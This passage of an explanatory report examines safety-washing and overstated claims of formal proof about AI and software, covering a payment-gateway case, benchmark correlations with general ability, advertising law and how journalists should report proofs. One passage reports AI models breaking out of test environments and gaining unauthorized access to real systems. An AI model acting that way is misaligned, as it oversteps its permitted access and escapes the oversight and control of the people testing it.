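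An engineer then spends an afternoon studying the theorem and finds that it assumes every payment is greater than zero. If that assumption failed, a request to pay −£400 might lower the running total and make room for a payment of £900. Brightpurse's map shows that unverified code rejects negative amounts before they reach the gateway, and a quick test confirms this.

Over the next two days the engineer rebuilds the product. The proofs pass and use only Lean's standard axioms, but the fingerprint doesn't match because Brightpurse delivered version 3.2 and the proofs are for version 3.1. The company repeats the proofs for version 3.2, and the fingerprints then match.

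Finally, the wholesaler pays for two weeks of independent testing. A tester sends two £400 payment requests at the same moment, and both go through because Brightpurse runs two copies of the gateway for reliability, and each keeps its own running total. The theorem is about a single copy, so it is still true, but the product has spent £800 against a limit of £500.

Brightpurse sets the limit of each copy to £250, because connecting the two totals would need new code and a new proof. The existing theorem then applies to each copy, so together they can't approve more than £500 a day. But the agent can no longer pay any single invoice above £250.

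The wholesaler buys the product, arranges for a person to pay the larger invoices and check new suppliers, and puts this statement in the contract in place of the brochure's promise:

> Two copies of gateway version 3.2, each with a limit of £250, together approve at most £500 in payments per calendar day, provided that all payments go through them and that the clock, the database and the rest of the trusted base work correctly.

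## When is an overstated claim safety-washing, and when is it unlawful?

Safety-washing means presenting work or products as safer, or more relevant to safety, than the evidence supports. The term is a criticism and has no fixed legal meaning. An overstated claim generally breaks the law when it is likely to mislead buyers or investors about something that matters to their decision, or when the seller had no evidence for it. A company can safety-wash without breaking the law, for example by calling itself "deeply committed to safety".

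### Where the term comes from

The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. People who worked on AI ethics recall hearing "safety-washing" in 2018, and AI safety researchers were using it by 2022.

Greenwashing often involves something that does a little good. A hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels probably saves water, but it also cuts the laundry bill and is weak evidence about the hotel's overall effect on the environment. Similarly, a company can safety-wash with a valid proof by advertising a theorem about one small component as evidence that the whole product is safe.

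A reader commenting on *Beware safety-washing* objected to the comparison with greenwashing. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, the reader argued, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is doing it wrong. The reader also disputed one of the post's examples, companies that say "safety" when they mean that an AI model is unbiased and not hateful. The reader thought these qualities were relevant to safety, since developers who want harmless AI in the future should make it harmless now.

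This is a good reason to hesitate before accusing a company of working on the wrong problem, but it matters much less for claims of proof, because an outsider can compare the announcement with the theorem.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

AI companies usually support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability:

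1. They collected the scores of 26 AI models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
2. They combined each AI model's scores into a single capabilities score, using the weighted combination on which the AI models differed most. It captured about 71 percent of the variation in the scores.
3. They ranked the AI models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

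The measure of agreement is called Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of AI models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ means adding up the squared differences. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and opposite rankings give −100 percent.

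For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 percent low. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
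| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger AI model and then report the improvement as progress on safety, even though the larger model would probably know more about biological weapons.

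The choice of measure can matter as much as the property being measured. An AI model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. A company could therefore truthfully report a better Brier score even if its model's calibration had not improved.

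Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias benchmark as a safety result. The questions in that part contain enough information to settle the answer, and the benchmark includes them only for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on that part had a 76.8 percent correlation with general ability.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as the study's authors acknowledge. Improvements can also be worthwhile when the correlation is high. A chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users even if it improved only because it is larger, though the company can't fairly credit the improvement to special safety work. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and ranged from very small to fairly large. Correlations tend to be higher in such a mixed group than among models of similar ability, so the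 figures may be different for today's leading products.

Companies could misuse progress in theorem proving in the same way. An AI model that proves more theorems is better at mathematics, but this improvement makes nobody safer until someone uses the model to prove a property that protects people.

### Matching "provably safe" to its evidence

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), suggests checking for overstatement by asking exactly what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from a construct, which is abstract, such as intelligence. Many overstated claims use evidence about a criterion to draw a conclusion about a construct.

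The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected test of difficult science questions that companies use to support broad claims about reasoning. Some researchers also use GPQA in safety work, although Ren and colleagues found a 77.7 percent correlation between GPQA scores and general ability.

The guide concentrates on claims about what AI can do, but its questions suit claims of proof too. Suppose a company advertises a "provably safe" delivery robot:

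| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The robot is safe, which is a construct. Most people would take it to mean that the robot won't hurt anyone. |
| What did the company prove? | The software orders the brakes to engage whenever the sensors report an object within two meters, which is a criterion. |
| Do the two match? | No. The theorem doesn't cover a child whom the sensors miss, worn brakes or an icy sidewalk. |

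The company could correct the claim by advertising only what it proved. To keep the word "safe", it would also need evidence about the sensors, the brakes and the places where the robot operates, and most of that evidence would have to come from testing.

### Whether outsiders can trust the laboratories' safety reports

The leading AI laboratories publish safety reports that consist mostly of test results. In 2026, some of their staff publicly questioned whether the companies were careful enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He argued that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that the problem is the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps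 strengthening its safety and security practices.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He objected to a company that "has thrived by trial and error" still working that way as the consequences of failure grow.

A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating their competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's reply was unusually frank for a senior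 employee and would be hard to call safety-washing.

These criticisms are mainly about how the companies work, not about false statements in particular reports. An accurate report can describe an inadequate test, or a serious risk that the company decided to accept. The companies also disclosed some of the most damaging evidence themselves. In the summer of 2026, both announced that their AI models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Huamani says both paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

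OpenAI's reply is hard to assess because "keeps strengthening" could describe almost any company. The reply would have been useful if OpenAI had named a practice and said what changed and when.

In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" about the safety and security of AI. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI model is safe, so a company that wants to satisfy such a demand may be tempted to describe a narrower proof in broad terms.

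### Could criticism make companies publish less?

Companies that publish their proofs and code are easier to criticize. Gunton could audit SP1 Hypercube because Succinct had published its proofs, and Kobeissi could audit libcrux because the code was public. A competitor that published nothing would have avoided such embarrassment. If critics treat every published mistake as a scandal, companies may keep their proofs private and advertise in vaguer terms.

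Critics can reduce this risk by judging mistakes in published evidence less harshly than headlines that go beyond the evidence. A company that publishes evidence for others to check should be able to correct a mistake in it, such as SP1's vacuous theorem, without much penalty, especially if the company responds quickly. A headline that goes beyond the evidence deserves harsher treatment because the company could have avoided the problem by writing a narrower one.

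Regulators can also make secrecy less attractive by requiring a company to have evidence for its claims, even if it doesn't publish that evidence. Hiding the proof then doesn't protect the company from an investigation.

### The US rule on evidence

US law already takes that approach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. The FTC's policy statement on this rule (1984) adds that an advertiser that says "tests prove" must have at least the level of support it advertises. By the same reasoning, a company that says "mathematically proven" needs a proof, not just good test results.

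The timing of the evidence also matters. A company that advertises a proof in March and completes it in June had no proof to support its claim in March. The FTC may consider the later proof when it decides whether to bring a case, but a company can't count on that.

When a claim doesn't mention a particular kind of evidence, what counts as reasonable support for it depends on factors such as the consequences if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. AI has made many proofs about software cheaper, so a regulator could reasonably begin to expect more evidence from companies that sell critical products.

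A separate policy statement by the FTC (1983) explains when an advertisement is deceptive. It must be likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the customer's decision. The FTC normally presumes that information about safety meets the last condition. Three details are important for claims of proof:

- The FTC considers the audience. An engineer may understand "formally verified" to mean that some stated property has a proof, while an ordinary customer may take it to mean that the product has no bugs.
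- If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.
- Accurate details further down may not make up for a false headline, because many people read only the headline.

A company that announces "complete verification" and lists its assumptions in a technical appendix is therefore taking a legal risk, even if the appendix is accurate.

#### Praise and factual claims

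Advertisers have more freedom with puffery, which is praise that a reasonable buyer wouldn't rely on. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) cites a US appeals court that described two kinds: a boast too exaggerated for anyone to believe, and a claim of superiority so vague that it is only an opinion. The table shows how the distinction would probably apply to AI products.

| Phrase | Probable treatment | Reason |
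|---|---|---|
| "The most trustworthy AI" | Puffery | There is no agreed way to measure it |
| "Formally verified" | Factual claim | Someone can check whether a proof exists and what it covers |
| "Cannot hallucinate" | Factual claim, if buyers take it seriously | A single false answer could disprove it |
| "99 percent accurate" | Factual claim | Someone can measure it |

Context can turn praise into part of a deceptive claim. In one case, a seller argued that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. Calling an AI system "trustworthy" could similarly make a misleading statement about a proof more believable.

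### What happened to Workado and Pieces Technologies

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found it to be 53 percent accurate. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify only academic writing effectively but advertised it to average users. This is much like advertising a theorem without stating its hypotheses.

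The settlement became final in August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making claims about how effective such tools are unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep its evidence, notify eligible customers, and file compliance reports a year after the order and in each of the next three years. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for this evidence are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its AI model.

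State authorities can act as well. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarizes patthe records of patients for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

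To be 95 percent confident that the true rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. The reviewer would also need a precise definition of "severe", because a company can lower the rate by narrowing the definition.

According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its figures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces paid no money and denied wrongdoing, and Healthcare Dive reports that the company stands by its error rate. The agreement lasts five years, but HIPAA Journal quotes Pieces as saying that Texas could end it after one. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the figures were accurate.

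In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they falsely advertised an AI-powered "active listening" marketing service.

Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a more disputed FTC proposal, under which companies that alter an AI model's output to comply with certain state laws could face action for deceiving consumers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and they want the FTC to concentrate on protecting consumers. Their objection applies less to claims of formal proof, because the FTC could compare the advertisement with the company's own theorem.

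### Claims made to investors

Securities law covers what companies tell investors, so it matters for start-ups that raise money by promising provably safe or correct AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. They paid $400,000 between them without admitting or denying the findings.

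A year later, US authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when overseas workers did most of this work by hand.

These cases were about companies that allegedly didn't use AI as they said. A verification company would more likely have a real proof, so a court would have to decide whether the company had misled investors about what the proof covered. None of the US cases above depended on a formal proof. The VIPER lawsuit did, but it ended without a ruling.

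### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, either by making false statements or by leaving out important information. Courts and regulators can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims. The directive allows obvious exaggeration, as US law does. A separate directive on misleading advertising protects business customers, who buy most verification products.

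In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules to protect consumers. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to enforce them and fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The UK advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. Separate regulations protect businesses from misleading advertising.

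The EU's AI Act adds duties for providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it, and prepare technical documentation before they sell the system. The Act doesn't require a formal proof, and a proof about the software wouldn't replace the accuracy figures.

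The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Anyone relying on these duties would need to check the dates in the current text of the Act.

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had separate duties since August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. They must document how they trained and tested each model, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office if it asks. A company that gives the authorities misleading information can be fined.

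### What a regulator could demand

A regulator investigating a claim of proof can start with the same files that a careful buyer would request. It can also use legal powers that buyers don't have:

- **Evidence from the day of the claim.** The company should produce a dated log of the full proof run, for the version on sale when the advertisement appeared.
- **Evidence of what customers understood.** A survey could show whether they took "formally verified" to mean "free of bugs".
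- **Limits beside the headline.** The company could have to state the property and the main assumptions as prominently as the word "proven".
- **An independent audit.** An auditor could rerun the proofs and compare the theorems with the advertisement, as Texas allowed for Pieces' error rates.
- **Notice to existing customers.** People who bought the product because of the claim may need to add safeguards that they thought the proof had made unnecessary.

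## How should a journalist report a claim of proof?

A journalist should report what the theorem covers and the most important thing it leaves out. That is hard to do in a headline of a dozen words, and coverage of the two big software proofs of autumn 2026 was uneven.

### Headlines about Claude and Signal

Anthropic and Theorem proved that 239 test programs, built from 123 open-source libraries, don't crash on inputs under 64 MB. EconoTimes kept most of this in its headline, "Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points". Smith (2026) covered the same result for DevOps.com under the headline "Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries".

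The DevOps.com headline claimed more than Anthropic did, which had at least limited its claim to "security properties". Smith's summary kept that limit, so people who read past the headline got a better account.

Headlines about the Signal proof varied more. The theorems concern a small test program that uses libsignal, Signal's encryption library, for one-to-one conversations. EconoTimes was again the most exact, with "Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness", but few readers know that a harness is a program for testing other code. Newzroom dot Africa was easier to follow, reporting proofs that "Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications", so readers could at least see that the proof depends on a specification.

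A reader might still wonder who wrote that specification. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and that people reviewed every one. Near the top, it also lists what DeepMind verified and what it did not, including group chats and the phone apps. Other outlets could easily copy this, since the list takes only a few lines.

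VPNLab.io cites a 9to5Mac article headlined "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, a design for exchanging encrypted messages, but implements it in its own software. DeepMind's theorems are about Signal's compiled code, so they don't show that WhatsApp's programmers followed the design correctly.

The title of Kohli and Chaudhuri's DeepMind piece made this confusion more likely by referring to "Signal's Protocol". Ferreira's (2026) headline for Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, uses similar wording. The line below that headline calls a mathematical proof "one heck of a security blanket", which reassures readers without identifying what the proof protects.

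TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026), a podcast summary labeled as AI-generated and human-reviewed, goes furthest, suggesting that the most important code could soon be "mathematically proven free of bugs and backdoors". The Signal proof doesn't establish this even for Signal, because it leaves out key generation, an attractive place for a backdoor. In 2013, for example, newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a standard method of generating random numbers.

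### "Hacker-proof" code in 2016

In September 2016, *Quanta Magazine* ran an article about formal verification headlined "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed". DARPA had asked a team of hackers to attack Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter that engineers had fitted with verified software, including seL4. The hackers had six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect, but failed to take control.

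This was impressive evidence, but a failed attack can't confirm that code is hacker-proof, only that one team didn't find a way in during the time it had. The proofs were stronger evidence, but they covered only certain properties of certain components. The article was more careful than its headline and quoted Jeannette Wing of Microsoft, who said that researchers were not claiming to prove an entire system correct down to its circuits.

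In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that steal secrets by exploiting the way fast processors run instructions before it is certain they will be needed. The seL4 proofs did not model this behavior, so they remained valid but gave no protection against such attacks.

### A bug report that suggested a failed proof

A report can also understate what was proved. Kiran Gopinathan's post on kirancodes is titled "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug". Many readers would conclude that the proof had failed, but both bugs he reported were outside what the theorems about lean-zip covered.

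The post is confusing on this point. Gopinathan first writes that the version he tested contained only verified code, so any bug in it would be an error in the verified code. He later explains that the archive reader, where he found one of the bugs, never had any theorems. A reporter who relied on the first passage would have wrongly described that bug as an error in verified code.

Gopinathan himself thinks the lack of memory errors in the application code is the more remarkable result. A fairer headline would be "Verified compression code survives 105 million test runs, but bugs found in surrounding code".

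When someone announces a bug in verified software, a reporter should ask which theorem the bug contradicts. If it contradicts none, the proof still stands, although the company may have oversold it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

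A reporter on deadline had little chance of finding that error. One of the withdrawn papers was titled "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds". But someone with no mathematical training could have checked several other things that day:

- **The count.** The 722 manuscripts concerned 372 problems, and some reported only partial progress. A headline about 722 solved problems would have been wrong.
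- **The warning.** OpenAI's introductory file cautioned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reported the next day. Chen put the warning in the headline.
- **The proof code.** About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code that a computer could check, or roughly 325 papers. The other 400 or so did not.
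- **The links between papers.** If several papers rely on the same construction, one mistake can invalidate them all.

The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, so their withdrawal was no reason to doubt the papers that did. Lean would normally reject a proof with a sign error that breaks the argument. A reporter would have been as wrong to dismiss the whole release because of the three failures as to treat all 722 papers as equally certain.

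Three papers out of 722 is about 0.4 percent, but reporting this as the error rate would be misleading. Nobody could have carefully read hundreds of research papers in one day, so the papers without Lean code may contain other mistakes.

A reporter can write that the AI model "proved" a result if Lean has checked the proof and an expert has confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem. Otherwise, it is more accurate to write that OpenAI "published a proof that specialists have not yet checked".

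### Why success in mathematics says little about a product

Suppose an AI model attempts 1,000 theorems and proves 100. Lean, a proof checker, rejects the 900 failures, so every proof the company publishes is correct. If the model answered 1,000 customers with the same success rate, 900 of them would get wrong answers, because nothing would filter out the failures. TWiT.tv describes the advantage of having a checker in its account of DeepMind's system, which can safely discard millions of failed attempts because the checker rejects every incorrect step.

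Customers may also be using a different AI model and much less computing power. OpenAI had not released the model that wrote the manuscripts, and Chen reports the company's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Customers' questions are usually less precise than a mathematical conjecture, too.

The manuscripts are strong evidence that AI can do difficult mathematics, but to report on a product's reliability, a journalist needs its error rate on the tasks customers give it. Similarly, the Signal proof is evidence about Signal's code, but it doesn't show how often Gemini, which wrote the proof, gives wrong answers to the public.

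### Five questions for the company

The table lists five questions a reporter can ask on the day of an announcement. The answers for the Signal proof come from DeepMind's technical report and from VPNLab.io.

| Question | Answer for the Signal proof |
|---|---|
| What did you prove, and about which program? | Ten theorems about the security of one-to-one messages, for a test program that uses version 0.105.4 of libsignal |
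| Do my readers use that program? | No. The results should carry over to the phone apps only if the apps run the same protocol code unchanged. |
| What could still go wrong if the proof is correct? | Weak keys, faults in group chats, and leaks through timing or power use, among other things |
| Who can check the proof today? | Anyone with enough computing power, because the files are public |
| What is new about it? | It connects security guarantees for a whole protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation |

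A reporter with time for only one question should ask the third, because press releases often leave out the answer.

The fifth question is useful because claims to be first tend to get broader as they are repeated. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only to be first to connect "protocol-level security guarantees" to unmodified code by proof. VPNLab.io reports more broadly that nobody had previously formally verified, by any method, the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol. It also says that the work built partly on an earlier verification of Signal that was done without AI. A reporter should either include the conditions on such a claim or leave out the word "first".

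### Two experts to call

A journalist should consult two experts, one who knows the proof assistant and one who knows the subject. A Lean specialist can read the theorem, compare it with the press release, and look for unfinished steps or unusual axioms. For the Signal proof, a cryptographer could explain whether the proved properties matter and which attacks they leave open.

Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 shows why a reporter needs both a Lean specialist and a mathematician. A Lean specialist could have confirmed the proof, but it took a mathematician to explain that the proof solved an easier problem than the one Erdős intended.

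The reporter should send both experts the theorem as well as the press release. Otherwise they can comment only on the company's description of its work. The reporter should also ask the experts whether they work for the company, a competitor or a firm that sells audits. Such a connection doesn't make an expert wrong, as Kobeissi's findings about libcrux show, but readers should know about it.

If neither expert replies before the deadline, the reporter can use the company's technical report to describe what the theorem covers, and tell readers that no outside expert has reviewed the theorem for the article. Adding "the company says" does not fix a claim that is too broad, especially if the company made a narrower one.

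### Fitting the scope into a sentence

This pattern works for most proofs about software:

> [Who] has proved that [this program] [always or never does this], for [these inputs or uses], assuming [the main condition]. The proof does not cover [what readers are most likely to worry about].

A headline has room only for the program and the property proved. It should name the failure the proof rules out, such as a crash, and avoid words like "secure", "bug-free" and "hacker-proof". 9to5Mac's headline could become "Google AI proves key security properties of Signal's one-to-one messaging code", with no mention of WhatsApp.

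The table applies the pattern to the DevOps.com headline and the first sentence of Smith's summary.

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries | Claude Proves 239 Open-Source Test Programs Won't Crash |
| Opening | "Formal verification has long been the gold standard for software correctness." | Anthropic's AI model Claude has proved that 239 test programs, built from 123 open-source libraries, will not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 MB, assuming that the processor and operating system behave as modeled. The proof does not cover other ways of using the libraries, which may still contain bugs. |

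The new headline is shorter because it leaves out the 180 million lines. In the next sentence, the journalist should explain that Claude had to fix some of the libraries first. The fixes are also the more exciting part of the story, since Anthropic says some of the bugs "had eluded detection for years".
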